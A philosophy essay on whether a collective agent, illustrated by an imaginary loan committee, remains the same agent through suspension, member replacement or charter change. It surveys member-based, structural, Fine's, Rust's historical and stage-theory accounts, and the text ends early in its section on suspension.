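# Can a collective agent be paused or moved and remain the same agent?

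## What a collective agent is, and what it would be for it to stay the same

A collective agent is an agent whose parts, called its members, are themselves agents. Committees, companies, churches, trade unions and states are the standard examples. Philosophers who work on social ontology, the study of what kind of things groups, laws and money are, ask when such an agent persists, that is, when a group that exists now is the same one that existed earlier. The question matters in practice because people who have lent money to a company or state, signed an agreement with it or been harmed by it may need to know years later whether they are dealing with the same body.

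A small imaginary case raises most of the difficulties. Five people, A, B, C, D and E, form a committee that runs a loan fund and decides by majority vote. Its charter specifies five seats, how to fill an empty one, and the conditions for granting a loan. Its secretary records every decision in a minute book. The latest entry is a promise to lend money to a local borrower, and the committee has not yet paid the money out.

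Suppose the members stop meeting, and for two years nobody calls a vote or answers the borrower's letters. Then five people meet under the old charter and resume from the last page of the minute book. Is this the committee that made the promise, or a new one just like it? Or suppose the committee keeps working without a break, but five strangers replace all five members, or the members give up their meeting room and do all their business by post. Does the promise still bind the committee that now exists because that committee made it?

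The two-year silence is a suspension, a period in which a collective agent neither acts nor decides anything, and after which it may resume activity. The change of members or of meeting place is a transfer. It changes the committee's substrate, which is whatever carries out a collective agent's functions, namely its members and the medium through which they coordinate. A transfer may be gradual or happen all at once, and afterwards people say that the agent carries on. Can the committee stop and start again and still be the same agent? Can it move to another substrate and still be the same agent? Both answers depend on what sort of thing the committee is and on what "same" means.

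### When a group counts as an agent

Many groups are not agents. People born in 1990 form a group, for example, but it makes no decisions. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a highly influential account of which groups are agents in their book *Group Agency* (2011). As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises it, they require an agent to have representational states (beliefs), motivational states (desires or preferences) and a capacity to process these states and act on them. These conditions don't mention a brain, and a group meets them if it forms judgements about how things are, has goals, and acts on the goals in light of the judgements. It must also keep its judgements reasonably consistent, because a committee that holds both that a borrower can repay and that he cannot has no basis for acting.

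*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) argues that agency depends largely on flexibility. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, but it would be odd to call it an agent, since it copes with so little variation. A robot that stands fallen bottles upright on a table only just qualifies. It has to register where each bottle lies and adjust its movements to the bottle's size, shape and distance. People on a beach who form a chain to reach a child in danger in the water act together successfully, but on Pettit's view they are not a group agent. Nothing in how the group is organised determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had been out hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. One could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have come up with. A company or a club, by contrast, has "a plan, as it were, for making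 plans", so there is a fact, even if a somewhat indeterminate one, about how it would respond to situations it has never met.

The loan committee passes this test easily. If interest rates double or a second borrower applies, the members know how to arrive at a response because the charter gives them a procedure. An agent in Pettit's sense doesn't have to be acting at the moment, since the test concerns what it would do, so the committee passes even when all five members are asleep.

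Pettit adds that a group agent must be able to update its attitudes robustly over changes in its personnel. This is a condition on being an agent, and it implies that decision-making of a certain kind would continue after D and E had left. It doesn't settle the question of transfer, because it leaves open whether the thing that then makes the decisions is numerically the same as the thing that made them before.

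Human groups also need what Pettit calls acquiescence, which means that members knowingly play their parts and accept that others will play theirs. They can do so reluctantly. A worker who takes a job to avoid starvation still helps make up the company. Ant colonies and beehives pursue goals across changing circumstances much as a single organism does. Their members are agents too, but they contribute more or less mechanically. So acquiescence seems to be part of how people form collective agents, and a hive may be a collective agent without it.

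Last, a group agent needs a voice. Its members either authorise somebody to speak for it or construct a voice by some procedure, as the committee does by voting, and the group can then make commitments and honour them. This is why the promise to lend can belong to the committee, rather than being only a set of private promises by the people in the room. The essay *Collective Wisdom* makes a similar distinction. An expert panel or a central bank's monetary policy committee is a candidate for agency, but a random crowd of pedestrians is not, because it has no way of arriving at a joint judgement.

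A looser test goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and what he called the intentional stance. It counts something as an agent if we can predict what it does by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. If an outsider can predict a committee's letters by assuming that it wants its money back and thinks this man will repay it, then the committee is an agent, whatever its inner workings. In *Representation and Agency*, a piece about artificial agents, Shea contrasts views of this kind, on which representing a goal just means showing a certain pattern of behaviour, with views that require internal representations which the system calculates with. The committee plausibly satisfies both, since it behaves predictably and its minutes serve as internal representations from which the members reason at the next meeting. Groups with no records and no procedure are harder to classify, and the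 looser test will count more of them as agents than List and Pettit would.

### A view that four of the five members reject

For many groups, "the group thinks" is only shorthand for something like "most of the members think". List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes. An aggregate attitude summarises what individuals think by some rule, such as the majority or the average. A common attitude is held by all the members, who are aware that the others hold it too. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right. "Teenagers like Facebook" and "the markets expect the share price to fall" ascribe aggregate attitudes, so neither commits the speaker to an agent over and above the teenagers or the traders.

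The committee's judgements also look like aggregates, since they come from counting votes. But suppose that under the charter the committee lends if and only if the borrower can repay (P) and the loan serves the fund's purposes (Q). The members judge an application as follows.

| Member | P: he can repay | Q: it serves the fund | P and Q: so lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
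| C | yes | no | no |
| D | no | yes | no |
| E | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 3 to 2 | yes, 3 to 2 | no, 1 to 4 |

Each member is consistent, but if the committee takes the majority view on every proposition, it inconsistently accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q".

The committee can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the loan. It then refuses by four to one, but it cannot name a condition that the application fails, because each of the two conditions, P and Q, would pass by three to two if put to a vote. Alternatively, it can vote on P and on Q and draw the conclusion from the results, in which case it lends. If the promise in the minute book came about in this second way, the committee holds that it should make the loan, although four of its five members hold that it should not.

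If the charter sets two conditions, at most four of the five members can reject the conclusion the committee reaches. Each condition needs three supporters, which makes six acceptances among five people, so at least one person must accept both. With a third condition, all five can reject the conclusion, because nine acceptances are needed and five people can supply up to ten without anyone accepting all three conditions. For example, if A and B accept the first two, C the first and third, D the second and third, and E only the third, each condition passes three to two, but no member accepts all three.

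The same problem arises in courts. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes a case from the legal literature in which three judges must order a retrial if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it. If the court votes on each ground separately and reasons from the results, it denies the retrial that most of its judges favour. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox, and its general form, which applies to any group that has to settle connected questions, is called the discursive dilemma.

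List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a group's judgements depend on its members' attitudes, and so are not mysterious, but that the dependence holds between whole sets of attitudes and not one proposition at a time. Suppose that B, on the committee, changes his mind about the borrower's finances and rejects P. P now fails, three to two, and the committee refuses the loan. Yet no member has changed their mind about whether to lend, since A is still for it and the other four, including B, are still against it. An aggregate attitude, in List's sense, cannot change in this way, because it changes only if some member's attitude to the same proposition does.

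List and Pettit used results like these to argue for a stronger conclusion, that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this inference is invalid. Even if a group believes what few of its members believe, and its belief in one thing depends on their attitudes to other things, it does not follow that the group's beliefs are irreducible or that nobody could predict them from facts about the members. This seems right for the loan committee, at least, since anyone who has the table and knows the voting procedure can work out the committee's decision in a few seconds.

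Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, doubt that the formal conditions List and Pettit assume naturally describe how groups form judgements, and they compare the theory with data on how a real international regulatory board makes its decisions. The table doesn't resolve this doubt, because it stipulates a committee that votes on premises and then accepts what follows from them. It shows that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements in this way, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

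The question of persistence needs only the modest result that a judgement, and a promise based on it, can belong to the committee even though counting its members' opinions about the loan would not reveal them. If the promise is the committee's, we can ask whether the committee still exists. We could ask this even if the committee were nothing more than its members and their arrangements, although a reductive view might affect what sort of answer to expect.

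### One and the same

Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which is being alike, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. Two people who own "the same car" may own two separate cars that are qualitatively identical. Similarly, a neighbouring town might copy the loan committee's charter word for word and appoint five people with similar opinions. The two committees would be very alike, but a borrower who held a promise from one could not collect from the other. A committee can also change a great deal while remaining numerically the same. It might double its interest rates, change its voting rule and become rude to applicants, and describing these as changes in the committee assumes that it still exists.

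Jansen (2007), in *The Diachronic Identity of Social Entities*, defines identity as a relation that holds between any thing and itself and only between a thing and itself. It has three logical properties:

- It is reflexive: *a* = *a*.
- It is symmetric: if *a* = *b*, then *b* = *a*.
- It is transitive: if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*.

Being exactly alike also has these properties, so they are not enough to define identity. The clause "only between a thing and itself" distinguishes identity from exact likeness. The properties still constrain what anyone can coherently believe about the committee.

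A committee has five founding members. Each year one of them leaves and a newcomer takes the seat. K₀ is the committee at the start, and K₁ to K₅ are the committee after each replacement. If a committee always survives the loss of one member, then K₀ = K₁, K₁ = K₂, and so on to K₄ = K₅. Because identity is transitive, it follows that K₀ = K₅, although K₀ and K₅ have no member in common. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say at which replacement the original committee ceased to exist.

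Suppose that a committee, K, splits after a dispute into a northern committee, N, and a southern committee, S, each of which claims to be K. If K = N and K = S, then by symmetry N = K, and by transitivity N = S. But N and S are two committees, which can meet on the same evening and decide opposite things. So K is not identical to both of them, however good their claims. This is a case of branching, in which two or more later entities continue one earlier entity, so "continue" must mean something weaker than "are identical to". Cases like this, and others such as a club that lapses and starts up again, led the philosopher Derek Parfit to think that some questions about identity are empty, meaning that they have no true answer left to find once all the other facts are known.

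"Identity" also has social senses, which are not the one meant here. Jansen notes that people often use the word to answer the question "Where do I belong?", and then it refers to a feeling of attachment. They also use it to answer "Who belongs to us?", and then it refers to a group's picture of its typical member. A group whose members lose all sense of belonging will in many cases cease to exist, but that feeling is still not the relation between a group and itself over time. For example, the borrower is no worse off if E feels no attachment to the loan committee.

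### Types, structures and successors

A type is a general pattern and a token is a particular instance of it. People can give a social status to either. Jansen observes that when two states declare a river to be their border, they give the status to that particular river and not to rivers of its type. Bank notes, however, count as money because of their type, so a note that falls unnoticed behind the printing machine is money even though nobody has ever thought about that particular note.

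A charter describes a type. If a historian found the loan committee's charter in an archive and persuaded four friends to follow it with her, they would make a token of that type. They would not necessarily have brought back the token that made a promise to the borrower, and only a token can make or keep a promise. When someone announces that a defunct body "is back", this is often plainly true of the type, so it is easy to overlook that the question is still open for the token.

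Tokens also come in different sorts. Jansen calls something a continuant if it is present as a whole whenever it exists, and an occurrent if it is an event or process that stretches out over time. The committee is a continuant and its meetings are occurrents. We naturally say that a meeting which breaks for lunch and resumes at two is one interrupted meeting. Whether a continuant can stop existing and later exist again is more controversial. The period in between would be a gap in existence. A suspension may or may not involve such a gap, since a committee that does nothing for two years might still exist the whole time.

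Its structure consists of the roles in the group and the rules and relations that connect them. Here, that means the five seats, the majority rule and the secretary's duty to keep minutes. Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, describes an account by the philosopher Katherine Ritchie on which organised groups have structures with "nodes", and replaceable people fill the roles at the nodes. The people belong to the substrate, as does the room or the postal service through which they coordinate. Either the structure or the substrate can change while the other stays the same, as when the same five friends adopt a new charter or five new people take over the old one.

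It is harder to say where the promise itself exists. Jansen argues that a contract can exist without any document, since the parties can exchange promises aloud and their obligations continue after they finish speaking. Likewise, the figures on a bank statement represent the money in the account but do not constitute it. If he is right, the committee's promise would remain in force even if a fire destroyed the minute book, though the borrower would have trouble proving it. Keeping the minute book safe would not be enough to preserve the committee, either.

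A promise can also outlast the body that made it. Suppose the town winds up the loan committee and sets up a loan board, which takes on all the committee's debts under its founding document. The board is a successor, a distinct later entity that takes over an earlier one's rights, duties or role. This differs from persistence, in which one thing exists at both times. The borrower gets his money from the board just as he would have from the committee, and he may not be able to tell the difference, so payment of the debt doesn't show that the original debtor survived.

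To decide whether a group has stayed the same, philosophers look for a criterion of identity, a statement of the minimal conditions under which *x* and *y* are the same thing. Epstein insists that such criteria belong to particular kinds of group, and that no single criterion covers groups in general. He imagines a group whose members are whoever has a certain property. Ten people have the property from April to June, nobody has it over the summer, and eleven people have it from September to November. The membership rule is completely clear, but it doesn't settle whether there was one group that was empty over the summer or two groups, one in spring and one in autumn. Epstein holds that the answer depends on the kind of group, because some kinds are essentially continuous and could not have survived the summer.

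## What keeps a group the same group: its members, its structure or its history

If Epstein is right that different kinds of group have different criteria of identity, we should choose a kind before looking for its criterion. Much of the debate concerns organised groups, such as committees, bands, teams and companies, whose members hold roles in relation to one another. *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2022) gives a practical reason to start with organised groups: these are the groups people generally treat as agents and hold responsible for what they did.

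Different philosophers have proposed that a group like the loan committee stays the same group because of its members, its structure or its history. Kit Fine complicates the choice by letting both members and structure vary, and stage theorists also complicate it because they doubt that any group is wholly present at two different times.

### Members

On the simplest view, the committee is nothing more than its members, A, B, C, D and E. Groups at two different times are then the same group if and only if they have exactly the same members. This view is attractive because it doesn't require a sixth thing in addition to the five people. Hanschmann (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups*, adds that it fits well with methodological individualism, the view that social scientists should explain social events in terms of individual people.

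Groups can outlive their members, which is a problem for the simple view that a group is identical to the people in it. Hanschmann's example is the rock band AC/DC, which replaced its singer Bon Scott after his death and then released its most successful album. On the simple view, the band would have ended when Scott died. Similarly, if F takes over E's seat on the loan committee, the view implies that the committee that made the promise no longer exists.

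Horden and López de Sa, whose defence of the simple view Hanschmann discusses, reply that a phrase like "the committee" can refer to different people at different times. They compare it with "the temperature". The temperature is ninety and the temperature is rising, but ninety is not rising, because the second statement is about a series of values. In the same way, "the committee can survive E's death" could be about a series of line-ups. Hanschmann objects that to survive is to go on existing, and that only a single thing, or a single lot of people, can do that. This objection seems right about numerical identity. Horden and López de Sa can explain how statements about a changing committee can be true, but on their view the people who made the promise and the people who now sit in the seats are still two different lots of people.

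A set is no improvement if it contains only the current members, because a set cannot gain or lose elements. Nikk Effingham's proposal, which Hanschmann sets out in detail, uses a more complicated set to get round this. Each element pairs a moment with the set of people who are members at that moment. With years standing in for moments, and with G taking D's seat in the second year, part of the committee would look like this:

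{⟨year 0, {A, B, C, D, E}⟩, ⟨year 1, {A, B, C, D, F}⟩, ⟨year 2, {A, B, C, F, G}⟩, …}

The full version contains such a history for every possible world, because the committee could have had other members. The large set never changes, but the people vary from pair to pair, so E can be a member in year 0 and not in year 1.

Hanschmann's main objection is that sets, unlike groups, never stop existing. When the last members of a club decide to stop meeting, the club no longer exists, but the set of pairs still does. Effingham suggests that such a set is located wherever its current members are, so it has no location once the members have gone. Hanschmann answers that a set can exist without a location, as sets of numbers do.

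Another difficulty, which bears more directly on persistence, is that a set can record who belongs to a group at each time but doesn't supply a criterion for which later group is the same one. There are many sets to choose from, including one that pairs every moment up to the end of year 1 with the committee's members, and every later moment with the players in a local football team. Nobody thinks the committee turned into the team, but nothing about this set, considered as a set, marks it as the wrong one. To choose the right set, we would have to know who was on the committee in each year, and for that we would already have to know which later group was the committee.

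In *Social Mereology*, Hawley defends the view that groups are material objects and their members are literally parts of them. (Mereology is the theory of parts and wholes.) This makes it easy to see how a group can act in the physical world. A book group can wake a baby with its noise and bring its members prestige in the village, and a single thing seems to do both.

The standard objection to treating a group's members as its parts is that parts of parts are parts, so if the singer Simon Le Bon is part of the band Duran Duran, his nose is too. Hawley accepts this. The nose is part of the band without being a member, just as a dog's molecules are parts of the dog without being organs. Physiologists say which of the dog's parts are organs, and the band's own arrangements settle which of its parts are members.

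Lasagni lists Hawley among those who think that a group persists only if the same people continue to form it, but Hawley's own paper is more permissive. She points out that organisms replace their cells and are still made of cells, and she declines to assume that a whole has its parts essentially, although she allows that some groups may need their founders. Strohmaier's *Group Membership and Parthood* (2019) also places Katherine Ritchie and Paul Sheehy, two leading defenders of structure, in the tradition that treats members as parts. So one can hold that people are parts of a committee and still take any of several views about when the committee survives.

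The hardest cases for Hawley are pairs of groups with the same members. A standard example is the boards of the Massachusetts Department of Transportation and the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority. One might meet on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays. According to Hawley, either two objects can share all their parts, or the boards are a single object in two roles, as Boris Johnson was both Mayor of London and a Member of Parliament during most of 2015. She recommends the second option to anyone who does not already accept the first for things like a statue and the clay it is made of.

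The second option has trouble with changes of membership. Johnson completed his term as Mayor in 2016, and nobody thinks he then turned into his successor. If the committee is related to its five members as the Mayor was to Johnson, then a new object takes over the role when F replaces E, and only the role continues. The problem is worse if A, B, C, D and E also make up the town's library committee. On this option, there is one object with two roles. But if F then replaces E on the loan committee only, there are two groups with different members, and they cannot both be identical to the original object.

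Hawley's first option avoids this, because there were two objects all along. But then something besides their parts has to distinguish the loan committee from the library committee, and an obvious candidate is how the parts are organised.

### Structure

Sheehy holds that a group survives as long as its parts "continue to be organized in the relevant object-making fashion" (quoted in Lasagni), even if those parts are replaced. Ritchie takes an organised group to be a realisation of its structure of roles. In her 2013 account, the group exists as long as its members stand in the relations those roles require.

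On the structural criterion, an earlier and a later group are the same if and only if one structure has operated continuously from the first to the second. The neighbouring town's copy of the loan committee has exactly the same structure but is a different group, so the structuralist needs to follow one particular instance of the structure through time.

This criterion fits ordinary practice well. When a new editor replaces a retiring one on a journal's board, people say that the same board has a new member. The criterion also separates the loan committee from the library committee, because the same five people stand in different relations when they lend money and when they buy books.

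Hanschmann's counterexample to Ritchie's 2013 account is an imaginary climbing club. In 2010 it has three members. One decides which boulders to climb, another how long to spend on them, and the third where to have lunch. The third member dies in 2011. In 2015 so many people join that the original jobs become obsolete, and the club gets a president, a record keeper and a treasurer instead. In 2019 the remaining members lose interest and disband. Most people would say that one club existed from 2010 to 2019, but on Ritchie's account the original club ended, at the latest, when nobody had the job of choosing where to have lunch. Hanschmann also cites Nokia, which began in 1865 as a paper manufacturer and was primarily a telecommunications company by the 1990s. The job of pressing and drying wet cellulose must have disappeared along the way.

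Vacancies raise a similar problem. As Hanschmann reads Ritchie, people realise a structure only if every position in it has an occupant, although one person may occupy several. A baseball team without a pitcher has to forfeit its games, but it still exists. If the loan committee's structure has five positions that must all be filled, the committee ceases to exist when E resigns, and F's appointment then either creates a new committee or brings the old one back into existence.

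In later work, Ritchie allows groups to persist through changes of structure as well as of members. Lasagni notes that Ritchie suggests ways this could work, such as by appeal to a group's causal origin or its members' intentions, but does not argue for any of them. Lasagni's own amendments are meant to specify which changes a structuralist can allow.

Lasagni begins with membership. The band Florence and the Machine formed in 2007 with Florence Welch as its singer, and its other musicians have come and gone. When the drummer left in 2018, fans still considered it the same band. If Welch left, they probably wouldn't. Structure alone doesn't seem to explain this, since another singer could do the same job. Lasagni replies that a structure can include conditions on who occupies a position, and that these can be so strict that only one particular person meets them. In this band, only Welch can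 fill the singer's position, but another drummer can fill the drummer's. In a group like the Beatles, perhaps every position requires a particular person. A structuralist can therefore accept that some groups need particular members, and can explain why most do not.

Her second amendment concerns changes in the structure itself. Groups have the structures they have because of further social facts, such as charters, contracts, agreements and habits. Lasagni calls these the grounds of the structure, and she proposes that a group survives a structural change if the new arrangement is compatible with its grounds. She imagines a committee that awards a prize and switches from majority voting to unanimity. Her verdict depends on the charter:

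- If the charter permits either procedure, or leaves the choice to the members, the committee survives the switch.
- If the charter forbids unanimity, the group that votes unanimously is numerically a different committee.
- If the members elect a spokesperson whom the charter never mentions, the committee survives unless some other ground rules this out, for instance because an outside authority makes all the appointments.

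The same test applies to the Italian Parliament, which cut its membership from 945 to 600. Both the reduction and the procedure used to make it were compatible with the constitution, so it is still the same parliament.

The verdict that a forbidden change destroys the committee is hard to accept. Lasagni says that a committee which switched to unanimity against its charter would probably incur sanctions. But penalising a committee for breaking its charter makes sense only if the charter bound that committee. If the switch replaced the old committee with a new one, the old one is no longer there to penalise, and the new one has broken no rule of its own. Perhaps one could penalise the individual members, but it is more natural to say that one committee persisted throughout and did something it had no right to do. A charter directly governs only what a group may do, which seems to be a different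 question from what changes the group can survive.

Lasagni leaves two problems open. The first is how to identify the grounds. A band's record contract clearly counts, but it is less clear whether its fans' feelings do. The second is that grounds can change. Where there is a procedure for changing them, as when the members of a company unanimously amend its statute, she suggests applying the same test one level up and asking whether the amendment was compatible with whatever gave the statute its authority. But a family's habits can drift without any procedure, and then there may be no higher-level grounds to test the change against.

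### Form and matter that both vary

Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, agrees that groups are structured wholes but sees no reason why their structure should stay the same. A company may absorb other companies and shed divisions until it no longer has, in any reasonable sense, the structure it started with. He also imagines a society called the Inconstants, whose policy is to change their structure radically every year. The society might cease to exist if it ever kept the same structure for two years in a row.

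Fine thinks that groups are the same general sort of thing as tables and statues, and he explains both with two operations. The first, rigid embodiment, forms a whole from particular objects standing in a particular relation. For example, John and Mary as a married couple exist for exactly as long as they are married, and neither of them could be replaced. The objects are the matter of the whole and the relation is its form, and a rigid embodiment cannot change either.

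The second operation, variable embodiment, forms an object that can be one rigid embodiment today and another tomorrow. A principle ties these together by picking out what the object is at each time, which Fine calls the object's manifestation at that time. A family is a variable embodiment, since its manifestations include more people as children are born.

Applied to the loan committee, with R for the relations that the original charter sets up and R* for those under a completely new charter, this gives:

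- *m*₁ = A, B, C, D and E in relation R
- *m*₂ = A, B, C, D and F in relation R
- *m*₃ = A, B, C, D and F in relation R*

The matter changes from *m*₁ to *m*₂, and the form changes from *m*₂ to *m*₃. The committee is the variable embodiment whose principle picks out each of the three in turn. It is not identical to any of them, and it can be numerically the same throughout. On this account, the loan and library committees are distinct even if they always have the same members, because their manifestations relate those members in different ways.

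This seems a more flexible account of what kind of thing a group is than Ritchie's original proposal, and no less clear. It is less helpful about when a group survives, because that depends on which principle picks out the group's manifestations. Another principle picks out the committee's manifestations until Friday and the football team's from Saturday onwards. Fine favours "a rich abundance in the way objects can come together", so he may accept that this too defines an object of some sort. But then we need to know why the word "committee" doesn't refer to that object, which is the difficulty that arose for Effingham's sets. Fine shows where a criterion is needed but doesn't supply one, though a structuralist could use Lasagni's limits.

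Fine offers a clue about what principles are like for some groups. Suppose a university department sets up a grievance committee, and its by-laws say that no committee lasts more than a year unless the department consents. After a year the department votes to keep the committee going. The department's members are consenting to the continuation of that very committee, and would not be satisfied with one just like it. So part of what makes it true that the committee exists in its second year is people's attitudes about the committee itself. This looks circular, because we cannot state the principle without mentioning the thing whose principle it is. Fine compares it to mathematical definitions that refer to the object they define. He suspects the social case is less troubling, because the reference to the committee always occurs inside somebody's attitude, so the committee need not already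 be "out there" as a mathematical object would.

Terrone (2017), in *The Band of Theseus. Social Individuals and Mental Files*, gives attitudes a much larger role. His example is a rock band called The Ship, which replaces its guitarist, then its bassist and drummer, and finally its singer, Theseus. Terrone compares a community's shared understanding to an implicit encyclopedia with an entry for each band. When the guitarist leaves, the band remains the same if the community adds the news to the existing entry, but there is a new band if the community closes that entry and opens another. We usually update the entry, but a community that considered the departing member important enough might close it.

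This explains the case of Florence and the Machine fairly well. It works less well for the loan committee, since the borrower and the committee's members might want to write different entries. Terrone treats the entry as a norm for well-informed members of the community, so he can say that one side may be mistaken. But people who argue about what the entry should be usually give reasons, often about how the later group came out of the earlier one.

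### History

If a group can survive the loss of all its members and its whole structure, perhaps it remains the same group because of how each phase arose from the one before. Rust (2019) argues for a view of this kind in *Institutional Identity*, using the example of the English Crown. Egbert, a ninth-century king, and Elizabeth II both belong to its history. But according to Rust, no single thread of rules or functions connects all the Crown's stages, and neither does an unbroken chain of inheritance by the eldest child. Parfit had compared people to clubs to make it plausible that a person can persist without a common psychological thread. Rust adapts Parfit's account of how people persist and applies it to clubs and the Crown.

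If he is right about the history, the Crown is a counterexample to every criterion that requires some member, rule or function to last throughout a group's existence. One could reply that the Crown has kept one function if we describe it abstractly enough, for example as being head of state. But an elected president is also a head of state, so a function this broad wouldn't distinguish the Crown from an institution that replaced it.

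*Institutional Genidentity* (Rust 2023) draws its positive proposal from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. Lewin coined the word "genidentity" for the relation between two states when the later one arose from the earlier one through a single process. A hen is genidentical with the egg it came from, although it looks nothing like an egg and contains at most a small fraction of the egg's original matter. Which states are genidentical depends on the kind of process. A physicist who traced the egg's atoms forward in time would find them in many different places, whereas a biologist who traced its development would arrive at the hen.

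To extend this to institutions, Rust needs to say what kind of process connects their stages, and he describes two. In the first, institutions with explicit rules change through a rule for changing the rules. His model is Nomic, a game by the philosopher Peter Suber in which players may amend any rule, including the rule about amendments. By the end of a session, they might have replaced every original rule, including the one that determines who wins. As long as each move followed the rules in force at the time, Rust sees no temptation to say that they finished a different game from the one they began.

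Informal institutions change through their exemplars, the well-known cases that people have in mind when they think of the institution. Exemplars leave it vague which of their features are essential, so people can accept a new exemplar that lacks a feature of the old ones, and later another that resembles only that new one. Rust compares this to a game of telephone, in which each message is like the one before it but the last may be nothing like the first. He argues that this is why marriage in ancient Rome and modern marriage for love are stages of one institution, despite large differences in their purposes, rules, rights and duties.

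Suppose the loan committee's charter has a clause allowing four of the five members to amend any provision, including that clause. Over ten years they replace every provision, each time following the charter as it then stands. By Rust's reasoning it is the same committee. The reasoning extends to members if each newcomer takes a seat by the procedure then in force. It also explains why the neighbouring town's committee, however similar, is not the one that made the promise, since it didn't grow out of that committee. Applying the reasoning to a committee calls for some caution, because neither a game nor the institution of marriage is an agent with members. But a charter works enough like the rules of Nomic that doing so seems reasonable.

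On a historical criterion, a later group is the same as an earlier one if and only if it came from the earlier one through a sufficiently continuous process of the right sort. The main problem is specifying the right sort of process. Suppose that the members use the amendment clause to adopt a provision that winds up the committee, creates a loan board and passes all the debts to the board. The board came from the committee, and every step followed the rules. Yet it seems to be a successor rather than the same group, as stated in the provision itself. Lewin recognised a parallel problem in biology, since a chick also comes from a hen, and he distinguished the development of one organism from the lineage that links it to its descendants. Rust needs a similar distinction between a committee that develops and one that produces a successor, and rules of self-amendment don't obviously provide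 it. He remarks that some amendments to Nomic might break the connection if what they left was no longer a game, but the loan board is as much a decision-making body as the committee was. Splits raise a further difficulty, because two later groups then come from one earlier group.

This may matter less to Rust than to the borrower. Rust's account is pluralistic. He holds that Roman and modern marriage are the same by genidentity and different by resemblance, and that the appropriate sense depends on what one is trying to find out. But the borrower wants to know whether the committee in front of him is the one that made the promise. Being a later stage of the same process settles that only if the process belongs to a single committee.

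### Stages

Lasagni separates the question of which changes a group can survive from the question of what it is for anything to persist. She assumes that groups endure, meaning that they are continuants in Jansen's sense. There are two well-known alternatives. Perdurance theorists hold that a thing is spread out in time and has a different part at each moment, as a road has a different part in each village it passes through. Stage theorists (also called exdurance theorists) hold that the thing we refer to at a given moment exists only at that moment, and that it "persists" by being suitably related to other momentary things.

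Hansson Wahlberg (2014), in *Institutional Objects, Reductionism and Theories of Persistence*, argues that institutional objects are much easier to identify with ordinary physical ones if either alternative to endurance is true, although he thinks this has a drawback. For example, if the loan committee endures and loses E, its history differs from that of the five people it started with, so it cannot be identical to them taken together. But a momentary committee could be identical to the momentary five, because neither lasts long enough for their histories to differ.

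According to Isaac Wilhelm's theory, as Lasagni summarizes it, a group is a fusion, or sum, of stages. Each stage is a momentary object that has its members essentially, so a stage with F in place of E is a different stage. The group persists because its stages at different times are counterparts, meaning that they are related in whatever way matters for sameness over time. "The committee used to include E" is true because the present stage has an earlier counterpart that includes E.

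One advantage of counterparts is that they avoid a problem with the chain of yearly replacements from K₀ to K₅, where the transitivity of identity implied that a committee that survives each replacement survives all five. The counterpart relation need not be transitive. If it depends on similarity, each stage can be a counterpart of the next while the last is too unlike the first to be its counterpart. The stage theorist can therefore say that the committee survives each replacement but not all five together, which some people find natural.

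The drawback is that this relation is no longer numerical identity. If today's committee is just a stage, then it never promised anything, and we can say that it did only because a different thing, its counterpart, made the promise. Hanschmann's point about surviving applies here too, since no single thing goes on existing.

If the committee is instead the whole fusion, the same thing first promises and later pays, but we then have to say which stages belong to it. Suppose that all the stages of one committee must be counterparts of each other, and that every pair in the chain qualifies except K₀ and K₅. Then K₀ to K₄ make up one committee and K₁ to K₅ make up another, and the two share stages K₁ to K₄ for several years. To count only one committee, we have to make the counterpart relation transitive, and the argument about the chain then applies as before.

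Stage theory also leaves open what makes one stage a counterpart of another. It could be overlapping membership, similar structure or descent by an orderly process. So Wilhelm's theory doesn't compete directly with the accounts that appeal to these things. Like Effingham's and Fine's, it is a theory of what sort of object a group is, and we have to combine it with one of those accounts to determine whether the loan committee has survived.

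### The five accounts and the loan committee

The table below shows whether the later committee is the one that made the promise. In it, newcomers join under the charter's rules, one each year, and the committee rewrites its charter through the amendment clause. If the members instead replaced the charter without using that clause, Lasagni's test and Rust's test for institutions with formal rules would both count against the committee's survival, although Rust's informal process might still connect the earlier and later committees.

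| Account | F replaces E | Newcomers replace all five | The committee rewrites its charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | No, if the committee just is its members. Effingham and Hawley allow a yes but give no test for it. | As for one newcomer | Yes, if the committee just is its members, since they are the same people |
| Structure | Yes, unless the seat requires E in particular | Yes, unless some seat requires a particular founder | No on Ritchie's 2013 account. Yes for Lasagni, because the charter permits it. |
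| Form and matter (Fine) | Yes, if the committee's principle picks out the new line-up | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, unless its original structure is essential to it |
| History (Rust) | Yes, because the new line-up arises by the committee's own procedure | Yes, because each line-up arises from the last | Yes, because each amendment follows the rules then in force |
| Stages (Wilhelm) | A different stage, but very probably a counterpart | Depends on the counterpart relation. If it is similarity, perhaps not. | Depends on whether the relation follows members, structure or history |

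## Suspension: what it means to stop a collective agent and start it again

The loan committee can replace its members or rewrite its charter while it goes on granting loans. The two-year silence is different because the committee stops, and nothing else about it has to change. How much this threatens its survival depends on how completely it has stopped. A committee is inactive both when its members have gone home for the evening and after the town has abolished it, but only abolition gives the borrower reason to worry.

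### Idle, dormant or gone

A collective agent is idle if it is doing nothing but would act if it had a reason to. The loan committee is idle between its monthly meetings. The members know when they will next meet, and if an urgent application arrived, the secretary would call them together sooner. Fine imagines all the fellows of All Souls College, Oxford, going on holiday to Corsica at once. His point is that the college stays on the High Street even though the people who partly compose it are in Corsica. He also takes for granted that the college still exists, and it is hard to imagine anyone disagreeing.

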